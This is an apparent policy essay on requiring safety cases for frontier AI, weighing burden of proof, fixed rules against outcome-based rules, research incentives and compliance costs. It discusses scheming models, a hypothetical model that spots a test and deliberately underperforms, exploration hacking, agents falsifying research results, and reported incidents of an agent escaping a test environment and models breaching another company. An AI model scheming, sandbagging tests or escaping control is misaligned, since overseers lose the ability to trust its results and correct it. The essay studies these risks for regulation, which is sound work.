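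Regulators would also have to settle the details of the measure before a threshold could bind anyone. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. A model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 16 on it. A model that splits it into two tokens, and gives each a probability of 1/4, has a perplexity of 4, although it predicts the word no better. Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring per character of text.

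### Whether developers could meet the burden

Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but he objects that they probably can't meet it for the most dangerous systems, and won't stop when they fail.

Greenblatt made the argument in early 2025 about what he calls high-assurance safety cases, which would have to show that a company's total contribution to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, is very low over the company's whole lifetime. He suggests a limit of about 0.25%, based partly on ordinary death rates, such as the roughly 0.2% of people under 50 who die each year in developed countries. In the formula above, a cut-off of 0.25% corresponds to a harm about 400 times the benefit. If companies built AI within four years that outperforms the best human experts, he put the chance that they would succeed in making such a case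 at under 20%.

One reason is that the safety case would have to show that the model's weights were secure against theft by the most capable states, even if those states made stealing them a top priority. He doubts that any company could reach that level of security in time without crippling its productivity.

Another is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt thinks that even if all the evidence came out well, which he considers unlikely, he might still put the chance of scheming at around 3%. The company would then need to cut the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. It could try control measures, but he sees a 40% chance that they couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction at a cost a competitive company could bear.

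Companies could use earlier AI systems to speed up the safety research. Greenblatt's optimistic estimate is that this would add the equivalent of six years of work. Five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to speed up research tenfold, and a company would first need good evidence that those systems weren't sabotaging the work.

These are one researcher's estimates, and someone who thought scheming unlikely to begin with would get much better odds. They also concern the most capable future systems, so the developer of a weaker model may still be able to make an inability argument.

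The prediction that companies would not stop is based on competition between them. A pause long enough to produce a high-assurance case might last many years, and a company that paused alone would no longer be competitive. Greenblatt doesn't even think a relatively responsible company should always pause alone, because it could use its position to reduce the danger from others.

Recent behaviour gives Greenblatt some support. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* cites a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar safeguards. But OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned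 AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Companies do sometimes stop without a law, but these delays lasted weeks, and Greenblatt had expected companies to accept short delays.

In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His promise reverses the burden of proof in a safety case requirement, because a company that was still unsure would carry on.

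A legal requirement resolves Greenblatt's concern about whether companies would choose to stop, provided the regulator can refuse approval and enforce the refusal. But it makes the other concern, whether any company can meet the standard, more pressing, because a standard that nobody can meet amounts to a ban, even if legislators didn't intend one.

Supporters argue that requiring a safety case is useful even where the regulator lacks the power to refuse approval, because it changes how sparse evidence is described to the public. With the requirement, the public should hear that the developer cannot show its system is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause. Without it, the same evidence could be described as no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission.

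Greenblatt doubts that the first statement would move anyone to strong action. He expects developers to produce bad safety cases rather than admit they have none, which is one reason he prefers risk reports. He also warns that the finding may mean less than it seems to, because outsiders know so little about how companies train their models. A developer might fail to demonstrate safety only because outsiders don't have enough access to check.

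Both of his doubts are reasonable, but they apply mostly to a requirement without a reviewer. A developer can easily avoid making an admission itself, but would find it harder to dismiss a published decision by a regulator that has seen the evidence. If the law attaches a consequence to that decision, it can have an effect without alarming the public. The regulator should also say whether it found signs of danger, gaps in the evidence or a refusal to give access, since each calls for a different response.

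### When nobody can meet the standard

The burden of proof implies that the regulator could refuse every application, which might be right if the possible harm is large enough. But the regulator would then be running a moratorium of unknown length that covers only the companies within its reach. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he too wants development to slow down. A national regulator could not choose either course by ruling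 on safety cases one at a time.

A regulator can often grant a narrower approval. Suppose the developer in the example offers its model only to a few hundred vetted customers, which cuts the benefit to $200 million and the worst plausible harm to $2 billion. The cut-off rises from 1% to about 9%, so evidence consistent with anything from 0.3% to 4% is now good enough. The developer can learn from the restricted release and apply again. Restricting access helps against misuse because fewer people can use the model, but it does much less against theft of the weights or loss of control, which can happen before the company has any customers.

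For those dangers, the regulator can at least define what would end the refusal. Under Pachocki's version of OpenAI's proposal, companies would agree not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A developer would then know what research to fund, and the regulator would find it harder to keep changing the requirement. But the milestone would have to be a real test of safety, or companies would reach it and still be unable to make a safety case.

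The difficulty of proving safety is no reason to lower the standard and accept more risk, since it changes neither the benefit nor the harm. Greenblatt considers a limit of 5% more achievable than 0.25%, though he thinks even 5% would demand security that companies are unlikely to have in time. A better reason to accept more risk would be that refusing approval prevents less harm than expected, for example because foreign rivals are going ahead regardless. Companies will always have an incentive to claim this, so elected politicians should decide whether to accept a higher risk on those grounds. If they do, they should have to announce it as an exception, with an end date, and leave the safety case on record as having failed.

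## Flexibility compared with fixed rules

A regulator can write a specific rule that states which test or safeguard a developer must use, or it can set an outcome-based requirement that states the result and leaves the method to the developer. In the second case, the developer then writes a safety case to show that the method worked. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with road law in *From Principles to Rules*. A country can set a speed limit of 70 miles per hour or tell people to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers can check the speedometer to see whether they are within the limit, but the limit allows them to drive at 70 even when the road is icy and that speed is far too fast.

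### One danger under both approaches

Suppose a regulator wants to stop people with little technical skill from using AI models to break into company networks. It writes a rule that developers must run test X, a set of 40 hacking exercises, before releasing a model. If the model solves more than 10, the developer must install safeguard Y, a filter that checks each message and blocks requests for attack code.

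The rule works well at first. Model A solves 6 exercises, so its developer can release it without the filter. Model B solves 14, so its developer installs the filter. Both companies know in advance what the law requires, and an inspector can check compliance by reading the test records and trying out the filter.

A year later, models C and D both solve all 40. C is only slightly more capable than B, but D can carry out an entire attack by itself. The test can't show this difference because there is no score above 40, and the rule requires the same filter for both. The filter may be enough for C, but someone using D can split an attack into hundreds of requests that each look harmless. The filter lets them all through, and D's developer has still obeyed the law. If the regulator needs 18 months to write a harder test and choose a better safeguard, and the developer releases a model every six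 months, three more models come out under the old rule.

Test X can also make a model look safer than it is. Model E recognises the exercises as a test and deliberately solves only 5, so its developer doesn't need the filter. OpenAI's chief scientist expects models to get better at recognising tests, which would make this problem more common.

Suppose the regulator instead requires developers to show that a release will not noticeably raise the number of successful attacks by unskilled people. The developer of A can still use test X as evidence. D's perfect score rules out an inability argument, so its developer has to make a control argument, perhaps by monitoring whole accounts instead of single messages and paying skilled hackers to try to get past the monitoring. The regulator doesn't have to amend anything first. If D's developer sells it only to security teams that test their own networks,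 it can also argue that a filter on attack code would block the work its customers pay for, whereas the fixed rule would require the filter anyway.

This flexibility works only if the reviewer notices when evidence is out of date. A careless reviewer would accept model E's low score and approve the release. Questioning a test is usually quicker than amending a regulation, but the reviewer has to question the tests in every safety case.

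### Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry moved from specific rules to safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large North Sea platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. A week later the government set up a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge (Hansard, 1990). The inquiry concluded that the night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. A company can make that mistake even if it has all the equipment the rules list.

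Cullen's report on the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988 came out in November 1990 with 106 recommendations. They included a change from prescriptive legislation to goal setting, according to *The lifecycle approach to hazard management*, a conference paper from the oil company BP. Ministers accepted all the recommendations (Hansard, 1996). The new regulations required each installation to have a safety case, which the regulator had to accept before operations began. They took effect on 31 May 1993, with a transition period, according to Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) dates the end of the transition to November 1995. The more flexible system therefore came into force almost five years after the disaster and applied fully after more than seven.

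Other regulations limited operators' freedom by covering fire, explosion and emergency response. The industry's trade association also worked with HSE and contractors on guidance for designing platforms against fires and explosions. A company writing a safety case could therefore compare its methods with these regulations and guidance.

Some critics still thought the companies had too much freedom. Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, argued that the industry had exploited goal setting to gain wide discretion, while resisting any regulation with specific targets as "old-fashioned". The article is a polemic, but it describes a real danger. A company that wants to do as little as possible has as much reason to ask for flexibility as one that has found a better safeguard. To tell them apart, a regulator needs to set an acceptance criterion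 that it can enforce.

### Why British railways gave up safety cases

Britain introduced safety case regulations for its railways in 1994, according to HSE's *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations*. The government replaced them in 2006, and the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) gives the official reasons.

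The main reason was European law. A 2004 directive required train operators across the EU to have a safety management system, meaning organised arrangements for finding and controlling risks. Operators also had to hold a certificate showing that the national safety authority had accepted their system. The EU wanted common procedures so that trains could cross borders more easily. The British government also wanted less bureaucracy. It hoped to cut the number of operators that needed formal permission, perhaps by a quarter, and to move inspectors from assessing documents to checking what operators did in practice.

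The two systems were more similar than their names suggest. The official impact assessment called them "broadly comparable in intention and effect" and did not aim for a sudden improvement in safety.

| | Safety case, before 2006 | Safety certificate, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | No expiry date, with a review after three years | Up to five years |
| Important changes | The regulator must agree first | The operator notifies the regulator |
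| Can the regulator revoke it? | No | Yes |

The regulator no longer approved changes in advance but gained the power to withdraw permission later. This arrangement could suit AI, since a developer may change a model and the software around it many times a year, and waiting for approval each time would badly slow the work. It would be less suitable where a single release could do irreversible harm.

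The savings were uncertain from the start. The Department for Transport estimated that a new certificate would cost 70% as much as a new safety case, which cost a train operator £70,000 to £120,000. It estimated that over ten years a typical operator would do anything from saving £81,000 to paying £50,000 more. The department could not quantify the safety benefit of moving inspectors away from paperwork.

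Later surveys found modest savings. The rail regulator hired a consultancy to monitor the change. GL Noble Denton's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2010) reports that 6 of 11 respondents found certificates cheaper than safety case applications. But 8 of 15 said running the new management system cost about as much as maintaining a safety case, and 11 of 18 said inspectors' visits lasted as long as before. Most respondents saw no change in safety standards. Only 23 people answered the final survey, so the results mainly reflect the opinions of some operators.

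Railway operators still chose how to control their risks instead of going back to specific rules, and the Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016) describes the new duty as a "similar requirement" to the old one. On many lines, the 2006 changes also replaced the regulator's approval of individual new vehicles and works with verification by a competent person. Officials reasoned that a regulator should give direct approval only in the areas of highest risk. The example is therefore evidence against heavy paperwork and prior approval in an industry with well-understood dangers. It is much weaker evidence against them for frontier AI, which a regulator could reasonably place in the highest-risk group.

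The freedom to choose a method can be a burden for an organisation without its own experts. Heritage railways, which run old trains for visitors, opposed the loss of official approval. They had mostly received it for free, and the smaller ones might not have had anyone qualified to do the checks. The minister let them keep applying under the old system until 2008.

### The case for specific rules

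Large AI developers have experts, but they also benefit from knowing in advance what is required of them. Under the rule in the example, a developer can run test X on an early version of its model and budget for the filter months before release. Under an outcome-based requirement, it may spend the same money and then learn that the reviewer wanted something else. Schuett and colleagues warn that uncertainty can lead cautious companies to do more than necessary and bold ones to do too little. A clear rule is also often cheaper to comply with, although Buhl and colleagues note that a badly written one can force companies to pay for useless safeguards.

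Fixed rules are also simpler to enforce. A regulator can prove from the records that a developer skipped a required test. With a weak safety case, the regulator has to show that the reasoning was inadequate, and the developer's own experts will dispute this.

Engineers have long certified ordinary products by fixed tests. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, in *On Software Certification*, use the example of a baby walker, which has to pass precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes, to argue that software certification should likewise concentrate on the product. Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues complain in their 2010 slides, *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, that certifiers examine how a company develops its software "because we can". Their argument is persuasive where a test closely matches the harm. A laboratory can push a baby walker towards a step and see whether it falls, but nobody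 has a comparable test for whether an AI model will help cause a disaster.

Companies can also cheat on a fixed test. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test was running. Model E does much the same, although nobody programmed it to. But a developer can also game a safety case by choosing favourable evidence and hoping the reviewer misses the gaps. Buhl and colleagues leave open which approach is easier to game when a company's interests differ from the regulator's.

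Whether a fixed rule or safety cases cost the regulator less depends on how long the rule stays useful. Suppose a rule costs $4 million to write and $100,000 to check for each model, while reviewing a safety case costs $500,000 per model. The rule saves $400,000 per model, so it recovers its writing cost after 10 models. If it becomes obsolete after six, the regulator has spent $4.6 million, compared with $3 million for safety cases. A speed limit can last for decades and cover millions of drivers, so it is cheaper than reviewing each driver's argument for driving at a particular speed.

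### When safety cases are preferable

Buhl and colleagues do not think either approach is better everywhere. They list six conditions that favour safety cases. The last column of the table applies them to AI in December 2026.

| Condition | Why it favours safety cases | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts struggle to write good rules | Rules might require useless or inadequate safeguards | Holds for dangerous capabilities, much less for reporting |
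| Rules are slow to change | Outdated practices stay in force | Holds for statutes, less for codes and guidance |
| Developers know more than regulators | They can choose suitable methods more efficiently | Holds, except for intelligence about attackers |
| The risk is high | It justifies a higher cost of compliance | Holds for cyberattack; experts disagree more about other dangers |
| The law covers few developers | Total costs are lower and reviews can be more thorough | Holds if the legal threshold is high |
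| Those developers are wealthy | They can bear the cost and the legal uncertainty | Holds if the law exempts small firms |

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought most of these conditions were likely to hold for AI, but they called high risk only "possible" because experts disagreed about it. Two later events make the high-risk condition much easier to accept, although they don't establish the probability of a disaster. OpenAI's models compromised parts of another company in July, and OpenAI's Astra model has since met the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack.

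Rules about safeguards are still hard to write. When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024, developers mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding answers that people rated well. New research suggested that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule requiring the older method could have discouraged companies from trying the newer one. By contrast, Schuett and colleagues thought regulators could already specify what information developers should report, and the deadlines for incident reports in California and New York support this view.

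Rules in a statute are harder to change than rules in guidance. The EU finished its AI Act in May 2024, but the AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. A test that was demanding in 2024 could easily have been useless by then. A legislature can avoid some of this delay by stating the required outcome in the statute and putting the details in guidance that the regulator can revise.

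Officials in Europe can now demand information and access to models, which has narrowed the gap in knowledge between them and developers a little. But they still have to understand what they receive, and developers still learn about a new model first.

The last two conditions depend on how legislators decide which companies the law covers. California's revenue cutoff limits most of the law's duties to a few companies that can all afford experts. If a law uses only a computing threshold, more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper. A revenue cutoff, however, can exempt a small company with a dangerous model. A few specific rules could cover such a company without requiring it to write a full safety case.

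The list leaves out the regulator's skill. Buhl and colleagues did not count it as an advantage of either approach, because regulators need skilled staff both to write good rules and to review safety cases. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and say that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer more rules. The assumption is plausible, since finding a flaw in an argument is often easier than designing a test, though doing either well requires being able to see why a test has stopped working.

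Under these conditions, an outcome-based requirement works well for deciding whether a new frontier model is safe enough, while specific rules work well for reporting, record-keeping and safeguards that experts already understand.

### Combining rules and safety cases

Schuett and colleagues would start with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and make the requirements more specific as good practice emerges. In the meantime, regulators and independent experts would watch developers closely, and some officials might work permanently in the companies' offices. Governments would also urgently have to build their own expertise, since principles are of little use to a regulator that can't judge how companies apply them.

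In the example, the regulator might learn from several safety cases that monitoring whole accounts catches attacks that single-message filters miss. It could then require such monitoring for every model that matches D in capability. Buhl and colleagues suggest repeating this process as the frontier moves, so that the leading companies write new safety cases while companies behind them follow rules drawn from earlier ones. Smaller developers would get more certainty, and reviewers could spend their time on the least familiar models. The rules would still need expiry dates, because better software tools can make a model more dangerous within a year even if its underlying ability stays the same.

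Nuclear regulation in the United States began with detailed requirements for power plants and shifted towards principles from the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues explain that the requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island, yet still seemed too burdensome. They also note that officials initially knew more about nuclear technology than the industry did, because the American military developed it first, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than companies. AI regulators have to learn from those companies before they can write good rules, and if the technology changes faster than they learn, they may never be able to turn principles into detailed rules.

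A regulator could also combine a rule with a safety case from the start. It could require every developer to run test X and to explain in the safety case whether the result is still informative. A developer whose model got a perfect score would then have to provide other evidence. The reviewer would still have to find out whether a model like E had failed on purpose.

Wassyng, Maibaum and colleagues (2011), in *Software Certification*, propose standard argument templates for each class of product. A template fixes the claims a developer must support, and the developer supplies the evidence. Goemans and colleagues' cyber template is an early version for AI. If the developers of A and B both used it, a reviewer could compare how each chose its exercises and would quickly see if one had left out a claim. Buhl and colleagues expect templates to also lower documentation costs.

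Defining the classes would be difficult because a general-purpose model has no single use. A regulator could group models by the argument their developers make and by how people access them. The developer of A would use a template for inability arguments, and the developer of D would use one for control arguments, with claims about how well the monitoring works and how fast staff respond. A model whose weights anyone can download would need another template.

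## Incentives to improve safeguards and tests

Supporters of a safety case requirement expect it to make safety research profitable. For example, suppose the developer of model D, which can carry out an entire cyberattack by itself, invents a way of monitoring accounts that catches 95% of the attacks staged by hired hackers, up from 60% with the old method. Adding this result to the safety case strengthens the support for the claim that the safeguards will stop attackers, so the reviewer is more likely to approve the release. If approval is worth $100 million to the company and the new monitoring raises the chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, the research is worth $20 million. A better test can also raise the chance of approval, because the reviewer has less reason to doubt the 95% figure if the hired hackers are more skilled than the likely attackers.

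Under the specific rule in the earlier example, the filter alone was enough for release, so the company would get no further regulatory benefit from account monitoring, however well it worked. Buhl and colleagues consider this one of the main differences between the two approaches, since developers have no regulatory incentive to go beyond the practices listed in the rules. They may still do so to please customers or avoid lawsuits.

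A safety case requirement also gives developers little incentive to improve safeguards if they are almost sure of approval, or so far from the acceptance criterion that the reviewer will refuse them anyway. A regulator could maintain an incentive for them by granting wider approvals for stronger cases.

### When presentation pays better

A developer can also improve its chances of approval by spending on presentation, for example by hiring persuasive consultants or picking the most flattering evidence. Suppose each $1 million spent on safeguards raises the chance of approval by *a* percentage points, and each $1 million spent on presentation raises it by *b*. The developer then has an incentive to favour safeguards only if *a* is greater than *b*.

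The table uses made-up values to illustrate this. The developer starts with a 30% chance of approval and has $10 million to spend.

| | *a* | *b* | Chance if it spends everything on safeguards | Chance if it spends everything on presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough review | 4 | 1 | 70% | 40% |
| Superficial review | 1 | 3 | 40% | 60% |

Under the superficial review, the developer does best by spending everything on presentation, which doubles its chance of approval without making its system any safer. Feakins and colleagues call safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". A superficial review also weakens the incentive to spend on safety at all. If approval is worth $100 million, each $1 million spent on safeguards brings in $4 million under the thorough review but only $1 million under the superficial one.

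Most developers would spend on both improving their safeguards and presenting them well, because the returns on each would fall as spending rose. Some presentation is useful, because a reviewer can't give credit for a safeguard they don't understand. How developers divide their spending depends mainly on how well the reviewer can tell whether a well-described safeguard is actually good.

Even a careful reviewer can reward a better safeguard only if someone can estimate how much it reduces the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. The developer pays people to get past an AI assistant's safeguards and records how long they take. It combines those times with experts' estimates of how much effort unskilled attackers would put in, and calculates how much the assistant adds to the yearly risk. If a new safeguard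 doubles the time an attacker needs, the developer can show the reviewer how far the estimated risk falls.

Testing continues after release. If the results suggest that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to reach the limit after all the safeguards suddenly failed, so responding within a month would be fast enough.

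Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It works best for attacks that take weeks or months to prepare, and they leave faster attacks as an open problem. They also warn that overcautious tests could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Still, a rough estimate that changes with the quality of the safeguards would give developers more reason to improve them than a reviewer's general impression would.

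### Safety case sketches as research agendas

No law yet requires a safety case before a frontier model can be released, so the evidence on how safety cases affect research comes from people who drafted them voluntarily. Their experience can show whether drafting a safety case helps research, but not whether the prospect of approval would lead companies to pay for more research.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) catalogued sixteen arguments that developers might use and rated each on how soon they could use it, how much confidence it could give and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument got the top rating on all three. Tests for dangerous capabilities rated well on the first two but poorly on the third, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities. The best arguments overall relied on monitoring,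 on models that reason in readable text, and on trying out safety methods on comparable test systems. Researchers could use the ratings to see which arguments need work.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to identify the gaps more specifically. Its 2024 *Safety cases at AISI* announced a series of "sketches", or outline safety cases, for models more advanced than any that existed. The writers would have to assume the results of experiments that nobody had run, but the institute wanted them to go into detail because people can find holes in a detailed argument more easily than in a general one.

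In May 2025, the institute's alignment team, which studies how to keep AI systems from pursuing harmful goals of their own, published a research agenda based on this method. UK AISI planned to turn the holes into well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science, then fund specialists from outside AI safety to solve them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also uses safety cases to organise research, arranging the company's work on misuse around inability and control arguments.

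*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how the method works. Its example is a hypothetical company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own AI research and fears that the agent will sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. People can't check everything the agent does, so the company trains it through debate. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and they narrow the dispute until a human can judge the point that remains. The company hopes to set the rules so that honesty is the winning strategy.

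The authors concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and named five areas for further research:

- better rules for the debate
- experiments on whether debate works in practice
- ways to stop a model from holding back during training, which they call exploration hacking
- methods for settings where a few errors could be disastrous
- a better understanding of how far honest answers lead to safe actions

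Researchers have since made the clearest progress on the rules of debate. Under the old rules, a dishonest debater could break an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent couldn't find the flaw, even if both knew there was one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead has the opponent estimate the probability that each part is true, and the first debater has to show that an estimate is wrong. If the first debater has hidden a flaw that neither can find, the opponent can assign low probabilities and the first debater can't reliably show that they are too low. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one.

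The proof covers only stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. For example, a conclusion that requires 100 independent claims to be true has a probability of about 90% if each claim has a probability of 99.9%, but only about 37% if each has a probability of 99%. A debater who can offer only an argument like this will lose on average even if it is right. The method therefore rejects some correct answers, but an honest opponent can still defeat false ones. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an early version, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

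The gap is therefore closed in theory for stable arguments, but it remains unclear how many real research questions have stable arguments. The sketch was only partly responsible for this progress, because it was written around the new rules and Geoffrey Irving worked on both papers.

The other gaps remain open. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) followed the sketch's recommendation to train models to hold back on purpose and test ways to detect and counter this, but they did not eliminate the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debater can be honest, follow the rules and still reveal information it shouldn't.

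Drafting the sketch affected the institute's priorities. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues write that it formed the basis of the alignment part of the institute's research agenda. In a discussion below the agenda, a member of the team said that drafting it had led them to see exploration hacking as a larger part of the problem. A reader who expected debate to fail still thought that many of the smaller problems were worth solving. This is an advantage of the method, since the research behind a failed safety case can still be useful for another.

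### Paying for research that rivals can use

A company that solves one of these problems can rarely keep all the benefit. Suppose a $30 million study leads to a safeguard that improves five developers' chances of approval, which is worth $20 million to each. The study is worth $100 million in total, but no developer will pay for it alone. If all five split the cost, each pays $6 million and comes out $14 million ahead.

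A safety case requirement could also give a company a reason to keep its results secret. If being the only developer able to win approval is worth $50 million, the company will pay for the study and hide the safeguard from its rivals, leaving the other four developers without it.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that companies are especially likely to neglect research on catastrophes. A chatbot that makes up facts loses customers, so competition pushes companies to fix it. Preventing a disaster that may never happen brings no such reward, and exploratory research has high upfront costs. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to be prioritised more or much more, though the survey doesn't measure how much companies spend on it. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance, ideally through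 a single specialised insurer that could also fund research for the whole industry.

A safety case requirement would solve part of this problem by making it commercially rewarding to prevent disasters. It would not pay for work that benefits everyone, so shared funding is also needed. The Alignment Project, a coalition led by the AI Security Institute, provides such funding with money from several governments and competing companies. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that the first grants went to projects in eight countries. The grants average £450,000, which could support a small team but not a major research programme.

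It is unclear how steady this funding will be. In March, Cummings expected a second round in the summer. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Tests that change no decision

Greenblatt worries that safety cases direct research towards the wrong tests. He thinks some researchers are building tests that would support a safety case if the results were good, but wouldn't change anyone's actions if the results showed danger. He would rather they produced evidence of danger that other people could understand. He also expects that writing a safety case would distort researchers' judgement, because they would have to argue that a model is safe.

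A developer seeking approval has a reason to avoid tests that could reveal problems. Suppose its model is certain to pass an easy test, and the reviewer approves 60% of safety cases that rely on that test. The model has a 60% chance of passing a harder test. If it passes, the reviewer approves the case 90% of the time, and if it fails, the reviewer refuses. The harder test gives the developer a 54% chance of approval, so it will choose the easy one, even though the public would learn more from the harder one. If the reviewer approved only 40% of cases based on the easy test, the developer would choose the harder one. It would also have more reason to do so if it could fix the problems that the harder test revealed and apply again.

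Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the way AI researchers currently approach safety cases, but not to the safety cases that engineers maintain throughout development, which gather evidence about risk much as he wants. This is a good answer about how people should write safety cases, but a company would still have a motive to choose the easy test.

Clymer's experience of drafting safety cases was the opposite of what Greenblatt predicts. Clymer expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking among researchers, and says that working on them improved his own understanding of how to reduce AI risks. His example is a fault that tests would probably miss but that would appear in use. If a model misbehaves once in 10 million conversations, a test of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of catching it, but a billion conversations with the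 public would produce about 100 cases. This led Clymer to think that developers may need a variety of models that don't share faults, so that one failure can't spread to all of them.

This is one researcher's account of his own work, and Greenblatt's view is largely a prediction, so neither is strong evidence about what would happen across an industry. The two disagree more about research than about policy. Like Greenblatt, Clymer thinks lawmakers should ask for risk reports in the near term, partly because safety cases take more work.

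If a legislature requires safety cases, it can make alarming test results have consequences. The regulator and the developer could agree before a test which results would lead to refusal, and the developer could be required to report every result. If outsiders write an opposing case, or "risk case", *Safety Cases* suggests that regulators fund it so that it gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A regulator could still reward people, on a smaller scale, for finding danger. In the misuse example, Clymer and colleagues have the developer pay its testers large sums for getting past the safeguards, and they exclude testers who own shares in the company.

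## Costs and the position of smaller firms

A developer that has to submit a safety case pays for the safety work itself, including harder tests and better-paid hackers, and for people to document that work and turn it into an argument. It then loses time while the reviewer reads the argument. Until the decision, it can't be sure that its model will pass, and this uncertainty makes it harder to sign customers or raise money.

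### Costs a careful developer would pay anyway

A careful developer would do most of the safety work without a legal requirement. OpenAI, for example, introduced new monitoring of its models that no law required. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a model needs, because it checks the model's internal activity at every token. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model and, since August 7, for all use of Astra with tools. On a training run that needs $100 million of computing, it would add about $20 million.

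But OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A regulator that required a control argument might have made the company pay for monitoring earlier. Even a developer that would eventually pay for monitoring without being required to may do so only after its first accident.

When British officials estimate the cost of a regulation, they try to count only the extra work it requires. For the building safety reforms, they left out anything that earlier laws already required or that companies did voluntarily, according to their *Impact assessment factsheet*. By that method, a monitoring requirement would cost OpenAI nothing, because it already has monitoring, and would cost a rival without monitoring the full 20%. This is a fair way to judge the law, but the estimate can be lower than the total a company pays for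 the required work.

A careful developer would also write much of the documentation without a legal requirement. OpenAI already prepares safety cases for its own leaders, but it would have to rework them for readers who don't know the company and answer their questions. A requirement would also add a wait for an outside reviewer and the risk that the reviewer wants something the developer didn't expect.

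### The price of waiting for a regulator

England's rules for high-rise housing show how large these costs can be. After the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017, Parliament required the managers of residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high to prepare safety cases. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Affirmative and negative Regulations under Part 4 of the Building Safety Act* (2023) put the cost of the rules for occupied buildings at about £2.2 billion over 15 years (range £1.6 billion to £3.3 billion). Safety cases account for only part of this estimate, which also includes digital building records, work with residents and dealings with the regulator. The department expected the duties to cost more in buildings where managers had neglected the risks than in well-run ones.

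Construction companies need a separate approval before they start building. The regulator checks their plans rather than a safety case, but they have to wait for a decision, as an AI developer would. *The cost of keeping tenants and leaseholders safe*, a table of estimates by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, puts the cost of submitting plans at £14,000 to £16,000. It puts the cost of delay at about £10,000 a week for each building, mostly in financing and lost rent. The firm points out that the government's summary of costs left out the cost of delay. A 10-week delay, for example, would cost about £100,000, more than six times as much as the submission.

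The actual delays were longer. The law gives the regulator 12 weeks, but in August 2025 the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks, according to the trade magazine Housing Today. A year later the median was 22 weeks. At £10,000 a week, the time beyond the legal limit would have cost a typical builder £310,000 in 2025 and £100,000 in 2026.

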